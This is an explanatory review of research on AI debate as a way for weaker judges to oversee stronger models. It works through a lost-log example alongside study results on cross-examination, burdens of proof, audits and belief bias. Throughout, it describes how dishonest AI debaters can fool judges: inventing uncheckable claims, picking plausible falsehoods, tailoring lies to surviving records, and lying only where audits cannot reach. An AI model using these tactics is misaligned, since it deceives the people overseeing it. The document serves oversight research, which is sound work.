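An AI judge that could read the whole story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between judging with no information and judging with the full text. The judge became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. The opposite happened when Bob searched for the best of nine falsehoods. A debater looking for the most persuasive argument about a story will often find a good quotation, and the story usually contains better quotations for the honest side.

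Khan and colleagues also tested a case closer to the missing log, in which the AI judge saw only the arguments, without quotations. Accuracy fell in both debate and consultancy because the liar could make things up. In another version, the debaters could use only quotations, and the judge did much better than when it saw both quotations and arguments. Free-form argument seems to have helped the liar more than the honest debater.

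"Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers" limits its results to debates in which debaters can give the judge verified evidence. Without such evidence, a dishonest debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is right. AI judges sometimes believed quotations marked as unverified, even after being told not to.

The 88% and 84% are therefore good evidence about facts that start out hidden but that a debater can then prove, and much weaker evidence about facts that nobody can prove. They may also slightly overstate how well debate works, because the AI debaters were trained to be honest and often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. A newer, less honest model could mislead judges much more.

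### Debaters with nothing private to show

A debater can easily be useful when it has information the judge lacks. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) examined how debate performs without that advantage. The study predates the debate training experiments described above, and it trained no debaters. It compared debate, consultancy and unaided judging on nine sets of questions, using about five million calls to language models.

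Three of the nine tasks came with an article that only the debaters could read. On these, debate beat unaided judging for every judge except the weakest, a small model called Gemma 7B. Letting the judge read the article worked even better, including for weak judges. If the administrator can get the log, they should read it instead of listening to a debate about it.

Five other sets, covering subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, had no article. The judge saw everything the debaters saw, and the debaters' only advantage was being more capable. Debate still beat consultancy, but its advantage over unaided judging mostly disappeared. Debate helped GPT-3.5 a little and made no clear difference to Gemini Pro 1.0. Gemma 7B did worse with debate than without it, and so did Gemini Pro 1.5 when it judged debates between copies of itself. On the last set, which combined text with images,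 debate made no clear difference either.

This contrast is limited evidence because the questions without an article include both mathematics problems, where the judge can check an argument by working through it, and general knowledge questions, where a debater may have learned a fact that the judge never did. Such a fact is much like the log, since the debater has no document to quote and the judge can't look it up. Khan and colleagues warn that stronger models may have learned things in training that they can't easily cite. But Kenton and colleagues mainly report the average over all five sets, so their headline result doesn't show how well debate works on facts of this kind alone.

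In experiments where an AI chose which answer to defend, it picked the right one 88% of the time when it had an article and 84% when there was none. In consultancy, the judges were about equally convinced whether it had chosen correctly or not. Adding an opponent made the judges much better at rejecting wrong choices (soundness) but slightly worse at accepting right ones (completeness).

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal looked more closely at how a debater can help a judge who has already seen everything. A strong model proposed solutions to 976 programming problems or 120 visual puzzles. A critic that was free to agree or disagree commented on each solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The judge's score gave equal weight to how well it judged right and wrong solutions. Compared with consultancy, the critic raised this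 score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of strong and weak models tested, and made no clear difference in the other two.

In the three successful pairs, most of the gain came from the judge approving fewer wrong solutions. Its approval rate for them fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. The critic often achieved this by giving the judge something to check. For example, if a program is meant to find the largest number in a list, a critic could point out that it returns 0 for a list containing only −5 and −2. The judge doesn't have to trust the critic, because it can trace the program on that list and see the mistake.

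Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. That makes sense if the critic contributes a fact the judge can check, because one good counterexample is enough. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the judge checked far less once a critic joined.

This study is good evidence that a critic can direct a judge's attention to the right place, but it has little direct bearing on the log because its judges had every fact they needed. Kenton and colleagues regard hiding the article from the judge as an artificial handicap, a concern that *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) takes up again. That handicap is realistic when the facts are unverifiable, but the hidden-article experiments still differ from the log because they include a tool that verifies quotations.

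### Traces in other records

A counterexample works because a claim about a program has consequences that the judge can test. A claim about the log may also have consequences the judge can test, even though the log is gone.

In the original story, the administrator gives a disk error a probability of 80%. Suppose the log really showed an expired password, as Bob says, and the administrator gives that the remaining 20%. Someone has since reset the password, so the account settings no longer show when the old one expired. But Bob points out that an expired password would probably have caused a failed login, and the company's login server keeps its own records. Say the probability of finding a failed login at that hour is 0.9 if the password had expired and 0.1 if there was a disk error, since people do sometimes mistype their passwords. The administrator looks and finds one:

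1/4 × 0.9/0.1 = 9/4

These odds put the probability of the true answer at 69%, up from 20%, so Bob wins. He only had to tell the administrator where to look, so the administrator didn't need to take his word for anything.

With this check, the verdict is right 90% of the time whatever the base rate, whereas Alice won every time without it. If the password had expired, the administrator finds a failed login 90% of the time and rules for Bob. If there was a disk error, the administrator finds no failed login 90% of the time and rules for Alice.

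A consequence has to be strong enough to overcome the prior. If the administrator had given the expired password only a 5% chance, the odds would have risen from 1:19 to 9:19, a probability of about 32%. Alice would still have won, and Bob would have needed a second trace.

Alice may be able to avoid the problem by choosing a different falsehood. If the question is what made the backup fail, she doesn't have to blame a disk. She could claim that the login server had a brief fault and rejected a valid password. Suppose the administrator finds this four times as plausible as an expired password, and that it would also leave a failed login 90% of the time:

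1/4 × 0.9/0.9 = 1/4

The true story is back at 20%. The failed login still happened, but both stories now predict it, so it no longer helps the administrator choose between them.

Alice might instead repair her old story by saying that the disk error damaged the stored password, which caused the failed login. This shouldn't change a careful administrator's estimate. The repaired story fits the evidence only because it describes one of the rare disk errors that cause a failed login, and the administrator already allowed for those by giving a failed login a probability of 0.1 after a disk error. The probability of the truth therefore stays at 69%. An administrator who finds the repaired story as plausible as the original will wrongly return to 20%.

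A false cause is much less likely to fit several traces than one. Suppose each false cause has an independent one in ten chance of predicting each trace, and Alice has nine false causes to choose from. The chance that at least one of them fits is 61% for a single trace, about 9% for two traces, and less than 1% for three. If Alice can vary the details of her story to produce a thousand versions, her chance of fitting all three traces rises to 63%. As a rough rule, Bob needs one more independent trace each time Alice's choice of falsehoods grows tenfold.

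This is encouraging for events that leave many traces. A disk that is really failing will probably produce more errors, and the administrator can run the backup again to check. Khan and colleagues suggest that debates about physics could use experimental data and debates about mathematics could use simulators. The method is weakest for events like the four-second network fault, which may have left no trace and which nobody can repeat.

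If Alice can see the surviving records before she chooses her story, she can look for a falsehood that fits all of them, much as the liar in the digit experiment adapted to the pixels already revealed. The administrator should therefore get Alice's full account before telling her which other records exist, and should try to stop her from changing it afterwards.

### Questioning a copy of the opponent

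Cross-examination is a way to hold a debater to one account. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues developed it at OpenAI in late 2019 while running debates between people about tricky physics problems (*Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*). They wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. Early debates fell well short, even with clever judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater would dodge questions, pretend not to understand them, or change the meaning of a word halfway through.

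In one example, a dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are really four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater argues that there are three primes up to 5 and two more between 5 and 10. The word "between" is ambiguous. If the second range includes 5, it contains two primes, but the debater has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, its only prime is 7. When challenged on the addition, the debater can say that 5 was excluded, and when challenged on the number of primes in the second range, the debater can say that it was included.

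When a debater makes an ambiguous claim, an honest opponent could ask which meaning it intended. In an ordinary debate this takes up the judge's time, and a dishonest debater can often tell from the question how the opponent plans to challenge it. Cross-examination lets the opponent question a separate copy of the debater from the moment it made the claim. The copy doesn't know what has happened since and can't communicate with other copies. This is simple with AI debaters, because one can rerun the model from that point in the conversation. The opponent may ask a question about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge.

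If every copy gives the same meaning, the liar's opponent knows which step is false and can attack it. If the copies disagree, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction. If each copy picks one of the two meanings at random, the chance that ten copies all agree is 2 × (1/2)<sup>10</sup>, or about one in 500. Even if each copy gives the less common meaning only 10% of the time, the opponent has about a 65% chance of getting both meanings from ten copies.

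Barnes and colleagues show that cross-examination makes debate considerably more powerful in theory, extending it from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that also includes problems whose solutions may be far too long for the judge to read. A debater can claim to have such a solution, and the opponent can question copies of the debater about any small part of it. The copies have to answer as if the whole solution had been written down in advance. They also found that cross-examination seemed to help in their practice debates, but they didn't report how much it raised the judges' accuracy.

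Suppose Bob cross-examines Alice about the log by asking two copies of her, separately, which drive had the error and when it happened. If Alice decided to blame a disk but never settled the details, her copies may invent different ones. Bob could then show the administrator that the copies named different drives, which would be strong evidence against her.

A dishonest debater can avoid contradicting herself by writing a complete false log before the debate starts, with an error on the second drive at 2:14. Every copy of her answers from this log, so Bob will never find two answers that disagree. He already knows exactly which of her statements is false, which is what cross-examination was supposed to tell him, but this doesn't help him because the administrator can't see that the second drive was working. In the prime number debate, by contrast, the judge can see that 7 is the only prime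 left.

An isolated fact is especially easy to lie about. If the only question is whether the log contained a disk error, Alice has to remember only one word. If she is careful, questioning cannot catch her, because her copies give the same answers as an honest Alice's copies would if the error were real. The earlier limit on the administrator's accuracy therefore still applies.

Cross-examination becomes useful again if other records survive. Once Alice's copies have named 2:14 and the second drive, she can't move the error to another time if the administrator discovers that the drive was switched off that night. Suppose her false log contains five such details, and each has an independent 20% chance of contradicting a surviving record. The chance that at least one does is about 67%, a risk she could have avoided by keeping the log vague. Alice will choose details she expects to be safe,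 so the real figure depends on how much she knows about the other records.

Honest debaters face some danger too. Suppose Alice is telling the truth but isn't quite sure of the time, so one copy in twenty answers 2:15 instead of 2:14. If Bob asks ten copies, he has about a 40% chance of getting at least one different answer, which he can present as a lie. A commenter on the post raised a similar worry about questions so obscure that two honest copies would answer them differently. The judge has to decide which inconsistencies matter, and a difference of one minute probably doesn't.

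Barnes and colleagues, who were not trying to solve the problem of the log, chose questions that met several criteria. One was that debaters should be able to answer from an understanding of the problem, "not just observational evidence". The group added this criterion after trying a question about the odd behaviour of a slinky, the coiled spring toy. Videos clearly showed what the slinky did, but neither the debaters nor the researchers could convincingly explain why. The group wrote that they didn't expect debate to work when a debater could only say that the evidence showed something, without knowing why.

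The slinky question would have been easy if the debaters could have played the video to the judge. Alice and Bob have a harder task because they have both watched the slinky fall but neither has a recording.

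## Judging rules when no evidence arrives

Suppose no evidence about the log turns up. Nobody saved a copy, the surviving records fit both stories, and cross-examination has exposed no contradiction. The administrator still has to score the debate, and Alice and Bob will learn from the score. The table shows what several rules would do if the administrator puts the probability of a disk error at 80%.

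| Judging rule | The log showed a disk error (Alice is honest) | The log showed no disk error (Bob is honest) |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more plausible side | Alice wins | Alice wins |
| Leave the question open | Draw | Draw |
| Make Alice prove her claim | Bob wins | Bob wins |
| Trust whoever answered first (here, Alice) | Alice wins | Alice wins |
| Punish lies that a later audit exposes | Bob concedes | Alice concedes |

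Only the audit, if it works, produces different results for true and false claims. The other rules use only the transcript, so the accuracy limit applies to all of them. But they reward different debaters, which affects what the debaters learn.

### Leaving the question open

A judge who can't tell which side is right could say so. Irving and colleagues propose rewarding debaters who admit ignorance, but only if they can successfully argue that the ignorance is justified. Otherwise a debater could avoid any hard question by saying nobody knows.

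In one example, two debaters argue about who would win a long board game, but they can play only 100 moves. Alice, whose side is losing, says the game will go on too long to settle. They then play, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to hold out. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that they could reach an answer. If he doesn't, Alice was justified in admitting ignorance.

In the dispute about the log, either debater could say that nobody can now establish what it showed, and the other, having no record to produce, could not disprove this. But Alice and Bob both know what the log showed, and the administrator is the one who doesn't.

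The AI researcher Sam Bowman described a similar rule in a talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, about work at New York University and Anthropic. The judge reports how confident they are in one of two answers, and this determines the debaters' rewards. If the judge is 75% confident in an answer, the debater defending it gets a small reward and the opponent gets a small penalty. But the judge should stay at 50–50 until one side has made a fully satisfactory case. A debater who is clear, cooperative and better at answering objections could still get 50–50 if the evidence is incomplete. Bowman is content for many debates to end this way, as long as the confident verdicts are right.

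A score of 50–50 gives Alice nothing, so she no longer gains by choosing a plausible falsehood. If the judge instead reported an honest probability of 80%, she would still be rewarded, whatever the log had shown. The administrator can still use the 80% figure when deciding whether to buy a new disk, because the debaters can be trained on a different number.

A judge who abstains only when feeling unsure would get less protection. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong verdict and 0.25 for an open verdict, so abstaining makes sense when the chance of a mistake is above 25%. The administrator puts that chance at 20% and rules for Alice. Since only one failed backup in five leaves a disk error in the log, the real chance of a mistake is 80%. A plausible falsehood makes the judge feel confident, so the judge has to ask whether the debater has proved the claim.

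Even trained judges find this hard. Bowman says that judges in the NYU experiments with human debaters confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of questions. He expects a successful case to look fairly close to a proof, which could make debates very long and expensive.

### How a losing debater can force a draw

Leaving questions open also lets a losing debater avoid defeat by shifting the dispute to something the judge cannot check. Suppose Alice falsely claims that the backup failed because the disk was full, and Bob points out that the disk has plenty of free space. Alice replies that, according to the log, a huge temporary file filled the disk and then deleted itself. The administrator could have settled the original dispute in a minute, but it is now about the log and ends in a draw.

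Suppose a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. In 60 of 100 disputes, surviving records would prove the honest debater right, and in the other 40 there is no evidence to check. An administrator who abstains without evidence decides the 60 correctly and leaves the 40 as draws, so the liar averages −0.6. If the liar learns to make half of the 60 uncheckable, the administrator decides only 30, the liar's average rises to −0.3, and the honest debater's falls from 0.6 to 0.3. All 30 verdicts are still correct, so a designer who measured only the accuracy of confident verdicts would not notice the liar's gain.

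Debate is useless if the best strategy is always to argue that nobody can know anything. Irving and colleagues call this a balance issue and note that designers can measure only part of it. Designers would notice if debaters admitted ignorance all the time, but they might miss cases where a debater should have admitted ignorance and the opponent couldn't show it.

Kovařík has argued against penalising both debaters for a draw, in a passage that Abram Demski, a researcher in AI alignment theory, quotes in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. In the example, a debater notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5%, but would also create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater should mention the flaw if a confused judge declares a draw, but it may be better to keep quiet if a confused judge makes both sides lose. The penalty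 would therefore discourage some of the honest objections that debate depends on.

It seems fairer to penalise only the debater who made the dispute uncheckable. Alice brought up the vanishing file, so the administrator could require her to prove it existed.

### Making one side prove its claim

Courts have long used this approach. The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence leaves a question in doubt. Garnett writes in *Demystifying the Burden of Proof in International Arbitration* that it can decide a case when there is little evidence.

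English courts can't leave a disputed fact open. Lord Hoffmann said in *In re B (Children)*, a 2008 case about care proceedings, that "there is no room for a finding that it might have happened." If the party with the burden of proof fails to prove the fact, the court treats it as not having happened.

A burden of proof doesn't automatically remove the influence of the judge's prior. New Law Journal's *Re B (children)* (2008) reports that, in the same case, Baroness Hale set the standard of proof at the simple balance of probabilities and said that courts should take inherent probabilities into account where relevant. An administrator who counted their own 80% prior towards this standard would decide that Alice had met her burden before she said anything. The burden changes the verdict only if the administrator demands evidence beyond the prior or sets the standard higher than the prior,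 perhaps at 95%.

If the administrator does so, Alice loses every dispute about a missing log. In the original story, where the base rate is 20%, this raises accuracy from 20% to 80%. At the company where 70% of failed backups leave a disk error, the same default would be right only 30% of the time. The default replaces the administrator's prior with the designer's, so the results depend on how good the designer's guess is, but the designer can study many past cases before choosing.

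Debaters will also adapt to the default. If whoever makes an assertion has to prove it, Bob can no longer win by inventing a network fault, but he can win by denying anything true that Alice can't prove. He may barely need to change his story, since "the password had expired" puts the burden on him, while "Alice hasn't shown that the password worked" puts it on her.

The burden should also depend on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The legal scholar Hay asks how courts should allocate it to minimise the total cost of handling disputes and getting them wrong. Suppose that overlooking an expired password does ten times as much harm as overlooking a failing disk, and that 70% of failures leave a disk error. Assuming a disk error by default then does an average of 0.3 × 10 = 3 units of harm per dispute, while assuming there was none does 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. The burden should therefore fall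 on Alice, even though her claim is usually true.

Sanchirico (1996), in *The Burden of Proof in Civil Litigation*, argues that scholars who look only at how courts should decide under uncertainty haven't convincingly explained why doubt should count against one party rather than the other. Sanchirico instead treats the burden of proof as part of the design of the whole system, and finds that a similar rule emerges from the best design.

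### When a burden brings out information

A well-placed burden of proof can sometimes give the judge information as well as decide who loses. *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) compares an arbitrator who investigates a dispute alone with one who hears from two opposing parties. Hearing the parties is strictly better, even when the arbitrator is on average as well informed as they are. Shin credits this to the burden of proof, which can extract information from "apparently inconclusive contests."

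Shin's model may not suit the administrator as well as it seems to. *Strategic Communication with Reporting Costs* (Emons and Fluet, 2016) describes it as a model in which the parties can disclose hard evidence and only sometimes have none to show, so a party's silence can be informative.

When Alice and Bob were equally likely to have a signed copy, their silences cancelled out. Suppose instead that Alice saves 90% of the logs she reads and Bob saves 30%, and neither produces one. The chance of this is 10% if there was a disk error and 70% if there wasn't, so the administrator's odds of a disk error become

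4/1 × 0.1/0.7 = 4/7

or a probability of 36%. The administrator should rule for Bob. The burden has fallen on Alice because she was more likely to have proof if she was right.

Shin's 1996 working paper on the same model traces the advantage to increasing returns, where each improvement in a party's information is worth more than the last. A similar effect appears if only Alice might have a copy and the administrator's 80% prior is correct. If the chance that she has one is below 75%, the administrator will rule for her even when she shows nothing, so accuracy stays at 80%. Above 75%, she loses unless she produces the copy. Accuracy rises to 92% when the chance is 90%, and to 100% when she is sure to have a copy.

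If evidence exists but costs something to present, the burden of proof also affects who pays. Emons and Fluet mention Hay and Spier's result that, when each party's cost of submitting evidence is less than the value of winning, the verdict is always right wherever the burden lies. Moving the burden then changes only how much the parties spend. The overwritten log is different because neither debater could recover it, so the judge learns nothing from their silence and moving the burden changes only the verdict.

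An arbiter can also choose not to hold a hearing. In an earlier model by Emons and Fluet, the parties can distort evidence at a cost, and the arbiter wants accuracy without too much expense. When the fixed cost of testifying is high enough, the arbiter does best to hear no testimony and decide on the prior alone. An administrator who knows in advance that a dispute will depend on a missing log could sensibly do the same.

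### One person's word against another's

Under Scots criminal law, prosecutors need two sources of evidence for a rape conviction, according to the *Statement on Lord Advocate references to the Court of Appeal* from COPFS, Scotland's prosecution service. If the only evidence is the complainant's account and the accused denies it, the accused goes free.

A panel of nine judges relaxed this rule in October 2024. They held that statements a victim makes during or shortly after a crime, while still suffering its effects, can count as a second source. The Independent reports that two statements from the same person previously could not corroborate each other.

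For the log, a judge following the old rule would ignore Alice's repetitions, since saying "disk error" ten times is no harder than saying it once. Under the new rule, the judge might look for something she said before she had a reason to lie. Suppose she messaged a colleague about a disk error minutes after reading the log. If she would do this 50% of the time when there was an error and 5% of the time when there wasn't, the message has a likelihood ratio of 10, which would raise the probability of an error from 20% to 71%. But an AI agent that expects to debate its work could learn to send such messages after every failure, whatever the cause, and their likelihood ratio would then fall to 1.

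### Trusting the debater who is usually honest

A judge might also rely on a debater's record. Demski imagined a debate that shows how this can go wrong. The debaters disagree about the sum of a long list of numbers, and the judge can add only two numbers at a time. The first debater says the sum is 92. The second says it is 91, with the first half of the list adding up to 50 and the second half to 41.

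The first debater calls this a lie but won't say which half is wrong or offer its own figures. It points out that whoever answers first can choose the true answer, which leaves the second debater to defend a false one. This gives the judge good reason to trust the first debater, so it wins without supporting its answer. Giving details would only have exposed it to attack.

Suppose the first answer has been right 95% of the time. A judge who always sides with it will be right 95 times in 100, and all five lies will succeed. The first debater then has no incentive to keep its answers accurate. If its accuracy drifts down to 60%, a judge who still relies on the old record will be wrong 40 times in 100.

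Demski pointed out that catching the first debater in a lie might not help either, because the lie could be about something that doesn't affect the answer. One of Demski's suggestions was to hide from the judge which debater had answered first. This would help with the sum, but in the dispute about the log, it would leave the administrator with only their prior about disk errors.

Paul Christiano replied that the judge should consider how much of the debate is left. When no time remains, the judge makes a best guess. If there is time for N more steps and nobody challenges a statement, the judge should assume that the debater who made it could have defended it in a debate of N steps. The first debater had time to dispute the 50 or the 41 and didn't, so the judge can accept both, add them and choose 91. If the first debater had disputed the 50, a shorter debate would have followed about the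 first half of the list, and so on down to two numbers.

Under this rule, the lack of a challenge is strong evidence for a statement when many steps remain and no evidence at the very end. Christiano acknowledged that the assumption is false early in training, when debaters haven't yet learned to challenge lies. He also said it is an open research question what a judge can infer from an answer that survives.

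In their rules, Barnes and colleagues similarly tell the judge to assume that one debater is perfectly honest, so anything both debaters agree on must be true. The assumption may be false, but they argue that if judges who make it prefer honesty to every dishonest strategy more than half the time, honesty is still the best way to play.

The log fails that test, because the administrator prefers a lying Alice to an honest Bob every time. Christiano's rule doesn't change this. Bob challenges Alice's claim at once, but the next debate contains nothing smaller to argue about, and when time runs out the administrator has to guess. Christiano said that very short debates are supposed to end this way, with the judge falling back on a prior and having low confidence in anything hard to establish. If Bob let the claim pass, the administrator could reasonably accept it. But a lying Bob has no reason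 to let it pass unless a false challenge might hurt him later.

### Punishing lies that come to light later

Some lost evidence turns up eventually. A technician might find an old copy of the log on a spare drive three months after the debate, and the company could then penalise whoever lied about it.

To see when this would deter Alice, suppose there was no disk error and she can either lie or concede. A win is worth 1 and conceding is worth c. If she lies, she wins, but with probability a someone later exposes the lie and she loses L. Her expected payoff from lying is 1 − aL, so lying pays only when

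aL < 1 − c

If conceding is worth 0.5 and the penalty for exposure is 5, she will lie only if the chance of exposure is below 10%. The table gives this threshold for other values.

| Value of conceding | Exposure costs 1 | Exposure costs 5 | Exposure costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 10% | 2.5% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 2% | 0.5% |

A larger reward for conceding makes honesty easier to enforce, but it can also tempt the honest debater to concede falsely. Early in training, before Alice has stopped lying, Bob gets nothing for telling the truth and 0.5 for conceding, so he may learn to concede to her lies. Auditors can prevent this by treating a false concession as a lie. If they expose 20% of false concessions, conceding falsely is worth 0.5 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.5, and Bob is better off telling the truth even though he loses.

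The company also can't make up for rare audits by raising the penalty indefinitely. Suppose there is a 2% chance that an audit will mistake an honest statement for a lie. With a penalty of 5, an honest win is still worth 0.9 on average. With a penalty of 50, it is worth nothing on average, and even an honest debater would rather concede.

The chance of exposure is also lower than the share of debates that someone audits. If the company reopens half of its disputes but recovers the log in only a tenth of those, the chance is 5%, and Alice will lie.

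Whether Alice lies depends on the chance of exposure for the particular log in dispute. Suppose the company keeps copies of half its logs in an archive and the rest are lost permanently. A lie about an archived log has a 40% chance of being exposed. If Alice can't tell which logs are in the archive, she faces a 20% chance of exposure on any log and always concedes. If she can tell, she lies about the logs that aren't in it. The company should therefore keep the archive's contents secret from its debaters, which may be difficult when the debaters are the agents that run its servers.

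Demski's *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* proposes a similar scoring scheme within the debate itself. A debater gets 1 point for apparently defeating the previous argument and 0 for conceding, and loses 2 if the next argument defeats theirs. This corresponds to c = 0 and L = 2 in the formula, so lying scores better on average than conceding only if the chance of defeat is below 50%.

The penalty for a defeated claim has to be larger than the gain from making it because the debate might end before anyone replies. If there is a 10% chance of that after each turn, a debater who gains 1 point from a lie that is certain to be defeated if the debate continues expects to gain 1 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1 points with a penalty of 1. With a penalty of 2, the debater loses 0.8 points on average.

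This scheme relies on the opponent to expose lies, so it works only if lies are easier to refute than truths. Demski later had doubts about the argument after a discussion with Rohin Shah. If a dishonest debater can always find another convincing reply, the judge cannot tell honest play from dishonest play. Alice and Bob can contradict each other about the log for as long as they like, so an audit has to get its information from outside the debate.

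### Facts that no audit can reach

If nothing will ever reveal what the log showed, a is zero, and the size of the penalty makes no difference. Lying is worth 1 and conceding is worth 0.5. Audits can then help only if debaters who learned to be honest about facts that someone might check stay honest about those that no one can check.

We can't tell from the rewards on auditable facts whether this has happened. A debater that is always honest behaves the same on those facts as one that is honest only when it might get caught, so training rewards them equally. The same problem arose with the AI guarding the diamond.

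Adding uncheckable facts to the training makes things worse. Suppose Alice is on the false side of 100 disputes. In 90 of them, a lie has a 20% chance of exposure, and in the other ten it has none. If she always concedes, she scores 50. If she concedes in the 90 and lies in the ten, she scores 55, so training rewards selective lying. Developers could avoid this by scoring the ten disputes 50–50 whatever the debaters say. That removes the reward for lying about them but doesn't reward honesty either.

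Honesty might carry over to facts that nobody can check. Always being honest is a simpler policy than keeping track of which facts someone might check, and a model might learn the simpler one. But a capable agent may already know where a company keeps its records, and so which facts can be checked. Carro and colleagues' models switched sides to suit the judge, and Kenton and colleagues' critic ignored instructions to be honest, although neither experiment included audits.

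Bowman describes a plan to train judges extensively in areas where researchers can check the answers, then rely on them in harder and more alien ones. He says whether this works is "a big open question." The early results came from areas where researchers could check the answers. Bowman's slides report that an AI judge's accuracy rose from 73% to 78% as debaters trained on the QuALITY stories.

Researchers want to know that they are improving on questions where they don't know what improvement would mean. Julian Michael, who led the NYU experiments with human debaters, describes this underlying difficulty in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*.

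As a partial test, researchers could keep secret copies of some logs that the debaters believe are gone, then compare how often debaters lie about those logs and about logs they expect someone to check. If 300 secret checks found no lies, we could be about 95% confident that the true rate of lying about such logs was below 1%. The researchers would have to keep the results out of training, since punishing the lies they found would turn the test into another audit. They would also need debaters that didn't suspect a test, and a model that had read about such experiments might well suspect one.

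## How far judges' prior beliefs decide verdicts in experiments

Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion sounds right. This worry matters most when a debate contains good evidence. Suppose someone argues that all roses need water and the plant on the windowsill needs water, so the plant is a rose. People are more likely to miss the mistake in the reasoning if the plant looks like a rose.

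### A prior that counts twice

A judge can rely on a prior without having belief bias. Kovařík and Carey describe an unbiased judge as one who starts from the true distribution of possible worlds, updates on each piece of evidence and works out an answer at the end. A judge with belief bias also lets the prior affect how strong the evidence seems, so the prior counts twice.

The disk drive's unchanged error count, for example, had a likelihood ratio of 1/8. It took a careful administrator from 80% sure of a disk error to 33%. An administrator with belief bias might find the same evidence unconvincing because it points to something unlikely, and treat its likelihood ratio as 1/2:

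4/1 × 1/2 = 2/1

This administrator is still 67% sure of a disk error and rules for Alice. Without the error count, both administrators would have stayed at 80%, so we can't tell from a verdict about the overwritten log which kind of judge made it.

When a debate contains evidence, it should move two judges in the same direction if they agree about how strong each argument is, even if their priors differ. If one judge becomes surer that a claim is true and the other surer that it is false, they disagree about the evidence, and belief bias is a likely reason.

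### People who disagreed about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) surveyed 650 people about COVID-19 and chose 68 as judges, half with mainstream views and half with sceptical ones. The judges ruled on 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles. Even correct general beliefs can mislead people about such claims. For example, someone who is sure that masks work might reject the true claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical ones.

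In each debate, one copy of GPT-4o argued that the claim was true and another argued that it was false. The debate lasted three rounds, and the judge could ask questions. The comparison condition was again consultancy. The AI systems could cite reference sources in both conditions. Judges gave an answer before and after each of the 896 sessions.

| Judges' views on COVID-19 | Right before debate | Right after debate | Right before consultancy | Right after consultancy |
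|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64% | 71% | 63% | 56% |
| Sceptical | 62% | 69% | 59% | 64% |
| All | 63% | 70% | 61% | 60% |

Debate improved accuracy by seven points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. Rahman and colleagues emphasise that debate beat consultancy by 15 points among mainstream judges and by only 5 among sceptics, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Debate's lead was larger among mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate.

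The two groups were also almost equally accurate at the start. A person's general view of the pandemic barely predicted whether they would be right about a particular claim, so comparing the groups is not very useful for studying judges whose prior on the disputed claim is wrong. The judges' first answers are more useful for this. Judges changed their answer in only about a quarter of debates. Those who began with a wrong answer switched to the right one a third of the time if they were at least 70% confident, and 62% of the time if they were less than 40% confident. A judge who uses priors correctly should behave roughly like this, since a stronger belief takes more evidence to overturn.

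In consultancy, judges who began with the false answer switched 75% of the time when the consultant argued for the true one, while judges who began with the true answer switched 51% of the time when the consultant argued for the false one. The arguments for true answers seem to have been more convincing, although judges who were right to begin with may also have known more about the subject. Judges abandoned correct answers much less often in debates, where an opponent could respond.

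Debate also made judges' confidence more realistic. On the squared-error score described earlier, where lower is better, judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. A judge who always reported 50% would have scored 0.25, which is better than judges did after consultancies.

### Concorde and mirror molecules

Carro, Mester and colleagues had earlier studied whether models choose sides to please a judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), they tested the effect of prior beliefs more directly. They cite a 2026 paper by Deans-Browne and Singmann, who found that when people rate everyday arguments, their prior beliefs affect the ratings more than the quality of the arguments does.

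Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological developments that many people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror molecules. They first asked each participant a general question, such as whether humans had ever developed aircraft that reliably flew faster than sound. They then asked a more specific one, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or funded research into them and concluded that they weren't viable. The researchers wrote each false answer to fit the false general belief, so someone who thought supersonic aircraft had never existed would be inclined to choose the second option.

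Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated the specific question. Each had three turns of up to 100 words. Neither had a text that the judge couldn't see, and neither knew what the judge believed. Participants were told not to look anything up, and each judged only one debate. The five experiments had 507 participants in total.

| Condition | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
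| Debate, general belief correct | 47 | 62% | 70% |
| Debate, general belief wrong | 45 | 20% | 44% |
| Debate, everyone | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy, everyone | 80 | 51% | 49% |

In the debate condition, 19 people changed from the wrong answer to the right one and only 4 changed the other way. More people started out wrong than right, so accuracy would have risen somewhat even if the arguments had been uninformative. If 23 people had switched regardless of which answer was right, we would expect accuracy to reach about 46%. It actually reached 57.6%, which suggests that the arguments were informative. Both belief groups also moved towards the truth, rather than diverging as we would expect under strong belief bias.

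The improvement is the best-supported part of the result. With only 92 people, the final accuracy could plausibly have been anywhere from about 47% to 68%, so we can't be sure that debate made people more accurate than a coin toss. The nine-point lead over consultancy could also be due to chance.

The people whose general belief was wrong improved the most, but 56% of them still chose the false answer after the debate. If a developer had used their verdicts to train debaters, the dishonest side would have earned more reward than the honest side. To train honesty, a debate has to lead judges to choose the true answer more than half the time, and a large improvement may not be enough if they start far below that.

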